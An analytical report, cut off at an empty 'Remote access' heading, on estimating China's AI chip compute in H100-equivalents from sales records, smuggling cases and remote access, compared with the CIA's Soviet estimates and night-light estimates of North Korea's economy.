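# Estimating a state's AI compute when data are withheld or false

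## What is being estimated, and who has reason to misreport it

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips to China, and whether the policy works depends largely on how many China has bought, built or borrowed despite it. No government publishes a reliable count, and many people who know part of the answer benefit from hiding or inflating it. Economists studying the Soviet Union and other closed economies faced a similar problem and worked around official figures by using trading partners' records, electricity consumption and other physical traces. Chips leave similar traces. Most of the work so far concerns China, whose compute several teams have estimated.

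The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The total depends on whether it covers only chips inside the country or also chips abroad that its firms use over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that China had about 1.8 million H100e inside its borders at roughly the end of 2025. Including the chips Chinese firms use abroad raised the central estimate by more than half, to 2.8 million, with a 90% interval (the range that should hold the true value nine times in ten) of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

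A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is a little over one million H100e out of about 20 million worldwide. This figure excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from every Chinese maker except Huawei. Three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e, "roughly a third" of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. Epoch and ChinaTalk therefore disagree far less than the figures of one million and 2.8 million suggest. However, ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

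### Territory, ownership, rental and use

"China's compute" can mean any of four quantities: the chips on Chinese territory, the chips Chinese firms own abroad, the chips they rent abroad, or the computation they actually perform. If an American cloud company owns a chip in a Malaysian data centre and uses it to serve a Chinese customer, the chip is Malaysian by territory, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Adding national totals that use different definitions can therefore count it more than once. Epoch AI's ownership data credits such a chip to the cloud company. Its "China" category means firms based in mainland China, wherever their chips are, not the Chinese government.

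American law gave Chinese firms a strong reason to rent chips abroad rather than own them. Since November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, a company headquartered in China has needed a US licence to receive advanced chips, even at a site in another country. Renting the same chips stayed legal for three more years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, and reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Since a chip lasts perhaps three to six years, these customers can use it for most or all of its working life. The remaining difference from ownership is that the US government can interrupt the lease.

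ChinaTalk's remote-access figure mixes leases with clusters that Chinese firms built for themselves abroad, so it covers both the second and the third quantity. It seems that Chinese firms can use this pool for large-scale training, although the article doubted it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The heavy data traffic in a training run passes between chips at one site, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. One reader replied to the article that China's limits on sending user data abroad were the more likely obstacle.

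The amount of compute China rents is very hard to estimate. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set a lower bound of 670,000 H100e from reported deals and an upper bound of about nine million, which is all that remains on the world rental market after the leading American labs have taken their share. King thinks the lower figure is much more likely, but with the 1.8 million H100e inside China, the bounds still allow a total anywhere from 2.5 million to almost 11 million.

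### Stock, flow and use

A stock is what exists at one date, and a flow is what arrives over a period. For chips the two connect as follows:

stock at the end of a year = stock a year earlier + chips acquired − chips retired or broken

Nearly all the evidence concerns flows: quarterly sales, customs entries and smuggling cases. Estimators add these up to get the stock. Epoch AI starts its Nvidia series in 2022, arguing that sales have grown so fast that older chips hardly matter. The figures for China support this. ChinaTalk counts the A100 chips China bought before October 2022 as about 62,000 H100e, roughly 3% of the compute inside the country, so leaving worn-out hardware in the total, as ChinaTalk does, makes little difference yet.

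Timing causes more trouble, because Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data centre. Orders come even earlier. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips by January 2026. ChinaTalk counted none of them. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so an estimator who mistook these orders for deliveries would have doubled their estimate of the stock inside China.

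Use is different again. Capacity is a rate, the most operations a fleet could perform each second; use is the number it performs over some period:

operations performed = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × seconds × share of chip time in use × share of peak speed reached

For 1.8 million H100e running at peak speed for a year, this gives about 1.1 × 10²⁹ operations. If the chips were busy half the time and reached 30% of their peak speed when busy (both figures are illustrative), the total would fall to 1.7 × 10²⁸. Authors use "utilisation" for either the share of time the chips are busy or the share of peak speed they reach, often without saying which.

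The first share has probably been low in parts of China. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained*, from March 2025, describes companies and local governments that rushed to buy chips without the skill to run them, and left them scattered across small, poor data centres or in places without customers. A count of chips includes all of these at full value. Even data on "users" usually measure capacity. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), for example, covers the computing power available to the leading AI developers, which is closer to use than ownership is but does not record the work done.

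### What an H100-equivalent measures

A chip's value in H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Developers now do most large-scale training with 8-bit numbers, which are short and imprecise. Nvidia's data sheet gives the H100 3.958 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, but this assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the model has zeros in a fixed pattern. Frontier training mostly doesn't use this mode, so Epoch AI halves the figure to 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Halving the figure for only one of two chips makes their comparison wrong by a factor of two.

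The number of chips a country has is a poor measure of its compute, because some chips are much slower than others. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists the speed of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. China bought about 1.5 million H20s by ChinaTalk's count, which add only about 224,000 H100e. The chip count itself can also mislead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once gave sales of a newer generation as six million by counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

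The H20 also shows that the unit misses memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. The last column of the table divides each chip's bandwidth by that of the H100. The H100 and H200 figures come from two data pages by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, *NVIDIA H100 SXM* and *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth relative to H100 |
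|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1.43 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1.19 |

Bandwidth matters because a language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights fill 70 GB, an H100 can read them at most 48 times a second and an H20 57 times. The H20's slow arithmetic matters little while the processor is waiting for memory. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, expected one of the chips that Nvidia was then preparing for China to run language models over 20% faster than the H100. The advantage from bandwidth shrinks when a server answers many users at once, because each reading of the weights then serves several answers and arithmetic becomes the limit. Training also depends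 heavily on arithmetic, so H100e is a fair measure for training.

Measured by memory bandwidth, China's 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their total in H100e. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* concedes that one aggregate figure "only captures part of the picture". H100e is the right unit for estimating how large a model China can train, but it probably understates how many people or software agents China can serve.

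### The controls

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022, based on their arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but almost the same arithmetic speed. BIS blocked those too in October 2023, in a package that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes as closing loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. The US government relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would license the much stronger H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced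 Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January, with case-by-case review, and the text in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China to half of what its maker ships to American users. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends the controls to remote access, which BIS (2026) says prevents Chinese firms from getting around the older restrictions through data centres in third countries.

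The remote-access rule has a low threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for chips bound for any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores about 15,800, the figure Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) used for an earlier rule, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s, at roughly 2.5 H100e each, are about fifty times that. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chinese companies could therefore lose access to a good part of the million or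 so H100e in ChinaTalk's remote-access estimate, even if no chips are moved.

### Who gains from a wrong number

Smugglers have the clearest motive to understate their sales. American prosecutors have charged Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company, and accurate records of such a trade could be used as evidence against the supplier. The buyers have less to fear at home, since reselling these chips is not illegal in China. Sellers there have to advertise to find customers, which is how reporters found dozens of them. But a Chinese AI lab that names the restricted chips on which it trained a model exposes its supplier and endangers its next delivery.

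Companies that rent out chips kept quiet about their Chinese customers even while such renting was legal. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, reports that the British company Nscale rents chips in Norway and Iceland to ByteDance, which at one time provided 73% of its revenue, but does not name ByteDance in its share-sale prospectus. Until November 2026, such silence protected a commercial relationship. Now it may also protect against enforcement, because BIS has made claims about the legality of earlier deployments, though Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. The threshold adds a reason to split a Chinese customer's chips among unconnected sites, or to record a Singapore subsidiary as the customer and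 omit its Beijing parent.

Other parties gain from a high number. A local official who has paid for a data centre would rather report its rated capacity than admit that it is half idle, and China's announced national computing totals rest partly on such reports. Chinese chip makers want orders and investors, and they quote peak speeds that their chips may not reach in practice. Epoch AI gives this warning about Huawei's figures. Several of the smaller makers have gone public or plan to, and their prospectuses deserve more trust than their press releases because a false prospectus can bring legal penalties. Beijing gains prestige from large domestic output and can use it to argue that export controls have failed.

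Nvidia has an interest in that argument too. Huang has said publicly that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI. Whether or not he is right, the case for keeping Nvidia out of the Chinese market weakens if Washington believes him. Nvidia also benefits if officials believe that little smuggling occurs. The same company can therefore have reason to overstate one component of China's total and understate another, and an estimator cannot assume that these biases cancel out.

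Some suppliers may prefer not to know who will use their chips. Under the remote-access rule, a supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve Chinese firms above the threshold. American export law defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so wilful blindness is a poor defence, but a supplier that asks few questions still collects less evidence against itself. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that, soon after the rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. It is unclear how much the cloud companies themselves know, and King could not establish whether they track their Chinese customers' share at all.

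## How economists measure closed economies, and how accurate they have been

The Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) study of the Soviet economy, from the early 1950s to 1991, was probably the largest attempt to measure an economy from outside. The Soviet government published many production figures but few national totals, and those totals exaggerated growth. Socialist totals also left out services because Marx held that services create no value, as the economist Byung-Yeon Kim explains in KDI's *Research Insider*. The other well-studied case is North Korea, which publishes far less and has been under severe trade sanctions since 2016.

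### Adding up tonnes

The CIA built its own total from the bottom up. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, describes how analysts combed Soviet handbooks, economic journals and newspapers for figures that they could fit together. (Noren was a CIA economist and largely defends the work.) For each sector they took the physical output of its products, such as tonnes of steel, multiplied each quantity by a fixed price and added up the results. They then combined the sectors:

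sector output = sum of (quantity of each product × its price in a base year)

growth of the economy = sum of (each sector's share of the economy × that sector's growth)

Suppose industry makes up 40% of the economy and grows by 6%, agriculture makes up 25% and grows by 2%, and everything else grows by 4%. The economy then grows by 4.3%. Because the calculation holds prices fixed, a factory that charges more without producing more adds nothing to growth.

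The method still needs trustworthy quantities and sensible weights. Soviet planners set prices that often had little to do with cost, so the CIA adjusted them to reflect the resources each product used, relying on tables of transactions between industries. Vladimir Treml of Duke University and his colleagues had partly reconstructed these tables from published fragments. The CIA also compiled its own indexes of industrial and farm production to avoid what Noren calls "devious official statistical practice". It estimated that Soviet industry grew by 8.6% a year in 1956–59 and 6.7% a year in 1960–63, about two percentage points less than Moscow claimed. In the Second World War, Allied economists had estimated German tank production from serial numbers, without official quantities, but no similar shortcut existed for a whole economy.

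### Errors in size and in growth

To compare the Soviet economy with the American one, the CIA had to work out what a ruble's worth of each kind of good would cost in dollars. It bought Soviet products and asked American manufacturers to appraise them. The result depended heavily on whose prices the analysts used. In 1955, Soviet gross national product (GNP, a country's total output) was 27% of America's in ruble prices and 53% in dollar prices. A country tends to make more of the goods it can produce cheaply, and these look more valuable at another country's prices. Dikhanov, a World Bank economist, argues that the choice of prices can affect a comparison considerably more than misreported data or hidden military spending.

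The CIA usually quoted the geometric mean of the two figures, 38% in this case. A review committee working at the request of the House intelligence committee later criticised these averages as meaningless. The two original figures do have a meaning. The dollar comparison roughly indicates the countries' relative ability to produce the Soviet mix of goods, and the ruble comparison their relative ability to produce the American mix.

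The CIA probably overestimated the size of the Soviet economy, because it took too little account of the poor quality of Soviet goods. Noren thinks that realistic corrections might lower a ratio of 50% to 40%, but no further, which would make that estimate a quarter too high. Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, put the true ratio at 30% or less, which would make the 50% estimate at least two-thirds too high. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan alleged an error of a factor of three. Trachtenberg (2014), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War*, considers the evidence for such a large error weak, partly because a country that poor could never have built the Soviet military. *The Tyrannical Numbers*, a CIA monograph, cites the congressional reviewers' opinion that the controversy might not have arisen if the agency had never published comparisons of size.

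Historians gained access to new documents after the Soviet Union collapsed, but they still did not agree on how much it had spent on defence. One document seemed to show that defence had taken about 24% of Soviet GNP, well above the CIA's estimates. Mark Harrison, the economist who had relied on it, later concluded that it was probably a forgery.

The record on growth is better. Trachtenberg shows how the CIA revised its estimates of average yearly growth, in per cent:

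| Period | Estimate made in 1967 | Estimate made in 1982 | Estimate made in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–55 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 1956–60 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 1961–65 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 1966–70 | – | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 1971–75 | – | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1976–80 | – | 3.0 (to 1979) | 1.9 |
| 1981–85 | – | – | 1.8 |

All three versions show the slowdown, and the CIA reported it at the time. But the 1990 revision lowered estimated growth in every period the two estimates share, probably in part because it used more recent prices than the 1982 estimate. These small reductions add up over time, so the Soviet economy grew 3.4-fold between 1950 and 1975 on the 1982 figures but 3.1-fold on the 1990 figures. An estimator who adds up yearly chip purchases to get a stock faces the same problem, because errors that all run in the same direction don't cancel out.

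Maddison (1998), in *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy*, found considerable merit in the CIA's work, particularly on growth rates, but Wolf thought the agency had persistently overestimated growth by at least a couple of percentage points. The table cannot settle this, because all three columns come from the same agency and were produced with similar methods.

The most damaging mistake was the CIA's underestimate of Soviet military spending. In 1976 the agency raised its estimate for 1975 from 34 billion rubles to between 55 and 60 billion. About 90% of the increase came from new information about prices and costs, and the agency's view of the size of Soviet forces hardly changed. Its analysts had counted the weapons fairly well but misjudged what they cost. Critics in Congress and the Pentagon nevertheless lost confidence in the estimates, just as better intelligence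 was improving the counts.

The defence estimates contained a second error. Soviet weapons purchases levelled off after 1975, but the CIA kept assuming that military spending was growing by 4–5% a year and did not announce the change until 1983. Noren recalls much resistance to the new figures from senior officials in the CIA and the Department of Defense, while President Reagan was building up American forces. An estimator's own government can therefore also favour a particular answer. Extrapolation is even riskier with chips, because the flow can change within months, as China's H20 purchases did in 2025.

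The CIA also misjudged how much oil the Soviet Union could produce. In 1977 it predicted that output would peak at 550–600 million tonnes a year by the early 1980s at the latest and then fall sharply. Output reached 603 million tonnes in 1980, dipped in the mid-1980s and rose to 624 million in 1987. The analysts correctly identified the industry's problems but underestimated its reserves and the government's willingness to move resources to Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan. Anyone who infers a ceiling on Chinese chip production from a shortage of some input could make the same mistake.

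### North Korea at South Korean prices

For North Korea, outsiders have less to work with. The government told the United Nations in 2021 that its gross domestic product (GDP) had been $33 billion in 2019 but, as Conversable Economist, an economics blog, notes, did not explain where the figure came from. Haggard, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Studying Economic Black Holes*, sort the alternatives into six types of source:

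- satellite measurements;
- information that aid agencies gather when the government lets them in;
- mirror statistics, meaning North Korea's trade as its partners record it;
- prices that informants collect secretly in local markets;
- surveys of refugees and interviews with them;
- official documents that reveal more than the government intended.

The most widely cited estimates of North Korean GDP come from the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, which has produced them for each year since 1991. It starts from physical quantities, as the CIA did, and supplements them with material from South Korea's intelligence service. It has no usable North Korean prices, so it borrows those of the South:

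value added = quantity produced in the North × South Korean price × South Korean value-added ratio

The value-added ratio is the share of a product's price that remains after the producer has paid for materials, fuel and other inputs. Suppose a tonne of steel sells for $800 in South Korea and the ratio is 25%. The Bank of Korea would credit a North Korean mill with adding $200 of value per tonne. If the mill wastes so much fuel that its inputs are worth $700, it adds only $100, and the estimate is double the true figure. The growth rate can still be right if the mill wastes the same amount every year. The Bank of Korea's *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2022* (2023) warns readers not to compare its figures directly with those of other countries.

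Critics think the growth rates are also wrong. The Bank of Korea estimates that North Korean GDP fell by 8.4% from 2017 to 2022, a period of tighter sanctions and then a closed border. 38 North's *Why and How Estimates of North Korean GDP* contrasts this with Byung-Yeon Kim's conclusion, based on refugees' testimony, that household income had halved and GDP had fallen by 25%. It attributes the gap mainly to unpaid labour, which the state extracts on a large scale and which South Korean prices do not reflect.

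That argument only partly works. GDP should include rice planted by unpaid students. Unpaid labour reduces household income but not national output, so incomes could fall much further than output without the output figure being wrong. The refugee estimate is also uncertain, because people who flee a country may not be typical of those who stay. According to Conversable Economist, such surveys are little help in estimating GDP, though useful on particular industries.

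A more serious problem is that counting tonnes of steel and rice leaves out services and the informal markets on which many North Koreans depend. If the Bank of Korea misses these markets, it would also miss their growth and contraction. The quantities themselves may also be wrong. NK News' *The flaws in the Bank of Korea's estimates* reports that satellite images and leaked data suggest some sectors produce less than the bank assumes.

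Whether North Korea's economy has recovered from sanctions depends mostly on the old disagreement over how far GDP fell, which three years of newer data have not resolved. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026), the Bank of Korea now estimates growth of 3.1% in 2023, 3.7% in 2024 and 3.5% in 2025, helped by arms production for Russia. This growth brings GDP to about 1% above its 2017 level if the earlier fall was 8.4%, but leaves it 17% below if the fall was 25%.

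### Output from light

Satellites offer a way to estimate output without any reports from the ground. Richer places usually give off more light at night, so economists take a region where they know both light and output and estimate the elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with a 1% change in light. They then apply it where they can see only the light:

percentage change in output ≈ elasticity × percentage change in light

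In 1989 the CIA used a similar method to check its estimate of Soviet GNP. A statistical relationship between GNP and physical indicators gave $5,360 per person for 1980, against $5,600 from price comparisons. Despite the close match, both figures could have been too high, because physical indicators can overlook poor quality just as price comparisons do.

Haggard and colleagues report that the Bank of Korea's estimates of North Korea's economy and a series based on night lights both declined during the famine years of the 1990s. After 2000, the bank's estimate of GDP per person stagnated while the lights series rose. The gap widened from the mid-to-late 2000s as informal markets expanded, which fits the suspicion that the bank's estimates left them out. For other countries, economists also use night lights to check official growth rates, or average the two, weighting each by its reliability.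 They can't do either for North Korea because it publishes no official series.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions*, used lights to measure the effect of the United Nations sanctions of 2016 and 2017, which eventually banned most North Korean exports. They compared 174 counties by estimating how much of each county's industry made sanctioned products and measuring how much its light changed between 2013 and 2019. Nobody outside the country had data on the size of its factories, so the researchers based their industry estimates on a list of 2,960 companies mentioned in two state newspapers, giving more weight to those that appeared more often.

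Counties whose products fell under the export bans dimmed more. Each additional 10 percentage points of exposure went with a drop in light of about 2.9%. To convert this into output, the researchers turned to Chinese counties with similar light levels and population density, where they had GDP figures for 2013–2018. These gave an elasticity of 0.419. Since the average North Korean county had an exposure of 55%, a rough calculation for the country is:

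0.55 × 0.287 × 0.419 ≈ 0.066, or a fall of 6.6%

The researchers weighted the counties by population and got 6.9%. This calculation treats a county with no banned exports as unaffected, although it would also suffer if its neighbours bought less from it. In a full model of trade between the counties, manufacturing output fell by 6.4% with the export bans alone and by 12.9% with the import bans added. Real income fell by roughly 15%.

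The evidence that sanctions hurt is much firmer than the figure of 12.9%. Allowing for each county's earlier light level and other characteristics shrank the estimated effect of the export bans from 0.287 to 0.105, which would reduce the result of the rough calculation above to 2.4%. The loss of imported inputs had no statistically significant effect on light when the researchers measured change from 2013, but a large one when they measured it from 2014. Prices do support the general finding that sanctions hurt, since goods under the import bans became 38% more expensive relative to other goods, though not in Pyongyang.

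Light also measures only part of an economy. The satellite passes over North Korea at about 1:30 in the morning, when it can detect factories on night shift but not farming or daytime trade. The government also rations electricity while lighting monuments that produce nothing. Street lights are less of a problem, because most cities turn them off before midnight, and the results hold when Pyongyang is excluded. Similarly, the CIA's forecasts of Soviet harvests from weather data and satellite images could signal a large change in the crop, but in most years the margin of error was too wide to show how much grain Moscow would need to import.

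### Do AI chips meet the conditions?

The sanctions study worked as well as it did because light and output had a fairly stable relationship, the researchers could measure that relationship in similar Chinese counties, and the North Korean government had no control over the satellite data. Chips meet these conditions better than GDP does in some respects and worse in others.

The uniformity of AI chips helps keep the relationship between their number and their computing power stable. Every H100 of the same version has the same peak speed, which Nvidia publishes, whereas an economy makes thousands of products whose relative values keep changing. An estimator who knows the number of H100s is therefore unlikely to repeat the CIA's mistake over the cost of Soviet weapons. The risk is greater with Chinese chips, whose quoted speeds are less reliable.

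However, the relationship changes with every new generation of chips, which arrives every year or two. A hundred thousand chips can amount to anything from 15,000 H100e (if they are H20s) to about 250,000 (if they are B200s). Floor space, electricity and sales revenue have the same problem as proxies, because a given amount of each corresponds to more computing power as chips improve. The elasticity for the Chinese counties was estimated from six years of data. A chip estimate that pooled six years would mix several generations and might fit none of them, so the estimator has to establish which models are present and convert each one separately.

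The choice of unit can also matter more for chips than the choice of prices did for the Soviet Union. Ruble and dollar prices gave results that differed by a factor of two, while measuring China's H20s by arithmetic speed and by memory bandwidth gives results that differ by a factor of eight. Averaging those two measures would be no more useful than the CIA's geometric mean of the ruble and dollar results.

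Analysts can use a good comparison to detect a false claim, even without local data. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ploughed up vast areas of grassland in the 1950s, the CIA looked at yields in similar Soviet regions and at conditions in Canada's spring wheat belt. It concluded that the new farms would yield on average little more than half of what official statements implied. For Nvidia's chips, analysts can use American data centres as the comparison, since an H100 under full load should draw about the same power there as in the state being studied.

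Chinese data centres may not run their chips as hard as American ones do. If the average chip in China drew only 60% as much power as an American one because it sat idle more often, an estimate based on power use that assumed American conditions would count only 60% of the chips. Huawei's chips are a further problem because they run mostly in China, and no more open country has enough of them to serve as a comparison.

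Beijing has little control over the evidence on imported chips, much of which sits in the accounts of Nvidia and its suppliers. The CIA had no comparable foreign sales records for counting Soviet tanks. Such records do not cover chips that China makes itself, and smugglers try to keep their sales out of them. Physical evidence is also easier to manipulate than it was in North Korea. To mislead economists with night lights, Pyongyang would have had to waste scarce electricity or shut down factories. A Chinese company can make its chips harder to spot by spreading them over several ordinary buildings, although this makes them less useful for large training runs.

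A handful of companies supply nearly all of China's AI chips, which makes their output less work to estimate than that of the Soviet bloc's chemical industries, to which the CIA once assigned eight or nine analysts. But having few suppliers can also make the estimate less accurate, because there are fewer separate errors to cancel each other out. If an estimate adds up 100 products of equal value and the figure for each is typically off by 20%, independently of the others, the total is typically off by only 2%. If one supplier accounts for 70% of the total and its figure is off by 20%, that error alone puts the total off by 14%.

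## Counting chips by source

Economists rarely count a country's machines directly. They take the investment that firms and governments made in each past year, subtract whatever has probably gone out of service since, and add up the rest. This is the perpetual inventory method, by far the commonest way to estimate a capital stock according to the OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for national statisticians:

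stock = sum of (investment in each past year, at today's prices × share of it still in service)

In the manual's worked example, 16 years of investment total 16,153 at the final year's prices. About 84% of the assets bought eight years earlier are still in service, but fewer than 1% of the oldest are. The surviving stock is 11,174, so an estimate that ignored retirement would be 45% too high.

The method suits chips better than it suits most machinery. It counts every surviving asset as if it were new, so the OECD accepts the result as a measure of productive capacity only for assets that keep their full efficiency until they fail. Lorries and lathes get worse with age, but a five-year-old A100 can do about as many operations per second as a new one. Counting in H100e also removes the need to correct for changing prices. For the chips inside a country, the formula becomes:

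stock now = stock last period + legal imports + smuggled imports + domestic output − retirements

This stock excludes chips that a country's firms use abroad, so an estimator who wants to include remote access has to add those chips separately.

### ChinaTalk's count

ChinaTalk estimated every term except retirements, adding up purchases since 2020. The first two columns of figures below give its results in H100e. The last two give each interval's width and the ratio of its upper end to its lower end.

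| Source | Central estimate | 90% interval | Width | Upper ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 175,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 1,151,500 | 7.0 |
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 540,000 | 2.0 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 3.0 million | 2.7 |

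Remote access contributes the most uncertainty, by a small margin. Together with smuggling, it accounts for about three-quarters of the combined width, while legal imports contribute almost none. Smuggling is much less certain than remote access relative to its size. It is also the most likely reason the total would be far too low, because its upper end is almost 900,000 H100e above the central estimate. ChinaTalk modelled smuggling by simulation from known cases. Epoch AI's higher estimate is 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

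The interval for the total is probably too wide. It adds up the four lower ends and the four upper ends, which would be right only if all four estimates were too low together or too high together. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and a rough calculation gives an interval of about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

Some errors may even offset each other, because an estimator can count chips under the wrong term. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. American officials suspect that some of the rest went to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia later said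 that it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses. If an estimator counts 50,000 chips as remote access when smugglers have taken them to China, the remote-access term is too high and the smuggling term is too low, but the total is right.

A weakness of the domestic term is that 78% of it comes from one supplier, Huawei. ChinaTalk's figures for three of the smaller makers stop at about June 2025, but this gap matters little because doubling all three would add fewer than 30,000 H100e.

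### Legal imports from the seller's accounts

Legal imports are the best-known term because the sellers are public companies that have to report their revenue. Nvidia does not publish sales by chip, so Epoch AI, whose data ChinaTalk used, worked backwards from money to chips:

chips sold = revenue from AI computing × share from one model ÷ average price of that model

Dividing Nvidia's H20 revenue by the chip's average price gives an estimate of how many it sold. Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from AI computing between February 2024 and January 2025. About 13% of this, or $13.3 billion, came from the H20, which sold for about $12,200 on average, implying sales of 1.09 million chips. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth in the following quarter. At about $11,400 each, that adds 400,000 chips, for a total of 1.49 million, almost exactly the number ChinaTalk gives.

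The price is the least certain of these inputs. Epoch AI considered anything from $10,000 to $15,000 plausible for 2024, and that range alone puts the number of H20s in the first of the two periods anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3 million. Because the H20 is so slow, the high and low estimates differ by only about 66,000 H100e. The same error in the price of a B200 would change the compute estimate far more.

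Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 specifically for China, so nearly all the revenue from these models came from there. Analysts therefore don't have to estimate China's share of worldwide sales, as they do for the older A100, which sold everywhere. ChinaTalk is least confident in its estimate of China's share of A100 sales.

Revenue is good evidence because the seller is legally required to report it accurately. Nvidia may want to influence what officials in Washington believe about China's compute, but misstating its sales would be securities fraud, and auditors check the figure. A Chinese company that hides its data centre still can't remove its payment from Nvidia's books. However, the auditors check only the revenue. The split between chip models comes mostly from executives' remarks to investors, and the prices come from journalists and analysts.

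Epoch AI was able to test its model when Huang said that Nvidia had sold four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next one, Blackwell, by October 2025. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total was only 2% too low, but it counted too many of the older, slower chips, so its estimate of computing power was about 7% too low (counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e). That is a good result for a method that starts from sales in dollars. Huang's figures left out China, though, so they support the method in general but provide little evidence about its estimates for China.

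The accounts also can't show where a chip ended up. Nvidia's revenue includes chips that smugglers later took to China, but they appear as sales to a server maker or a company in Southeast Asia. An estimator who subtracts known sales from the worldwide total to find the missing chips has to avoid counting anything twice. Epoch AI counted some chips twice in its data on who owns AI chips, because until April 2026 it didn't properly subtract Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. The error inflated the world total by about a million H100e, which was only 5% of the total but as large as ChinaTalk's entire estimate of remote access.

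H200 sales to China have been small since the Trump administration reopened the market to the chip. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China since December 2025, which would raise the count of legally acquired chips by less than a tenth. Chinese buyers reportedly ordered two million or more, and delivering them all would have made the count more than five times as large.

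### Remote access

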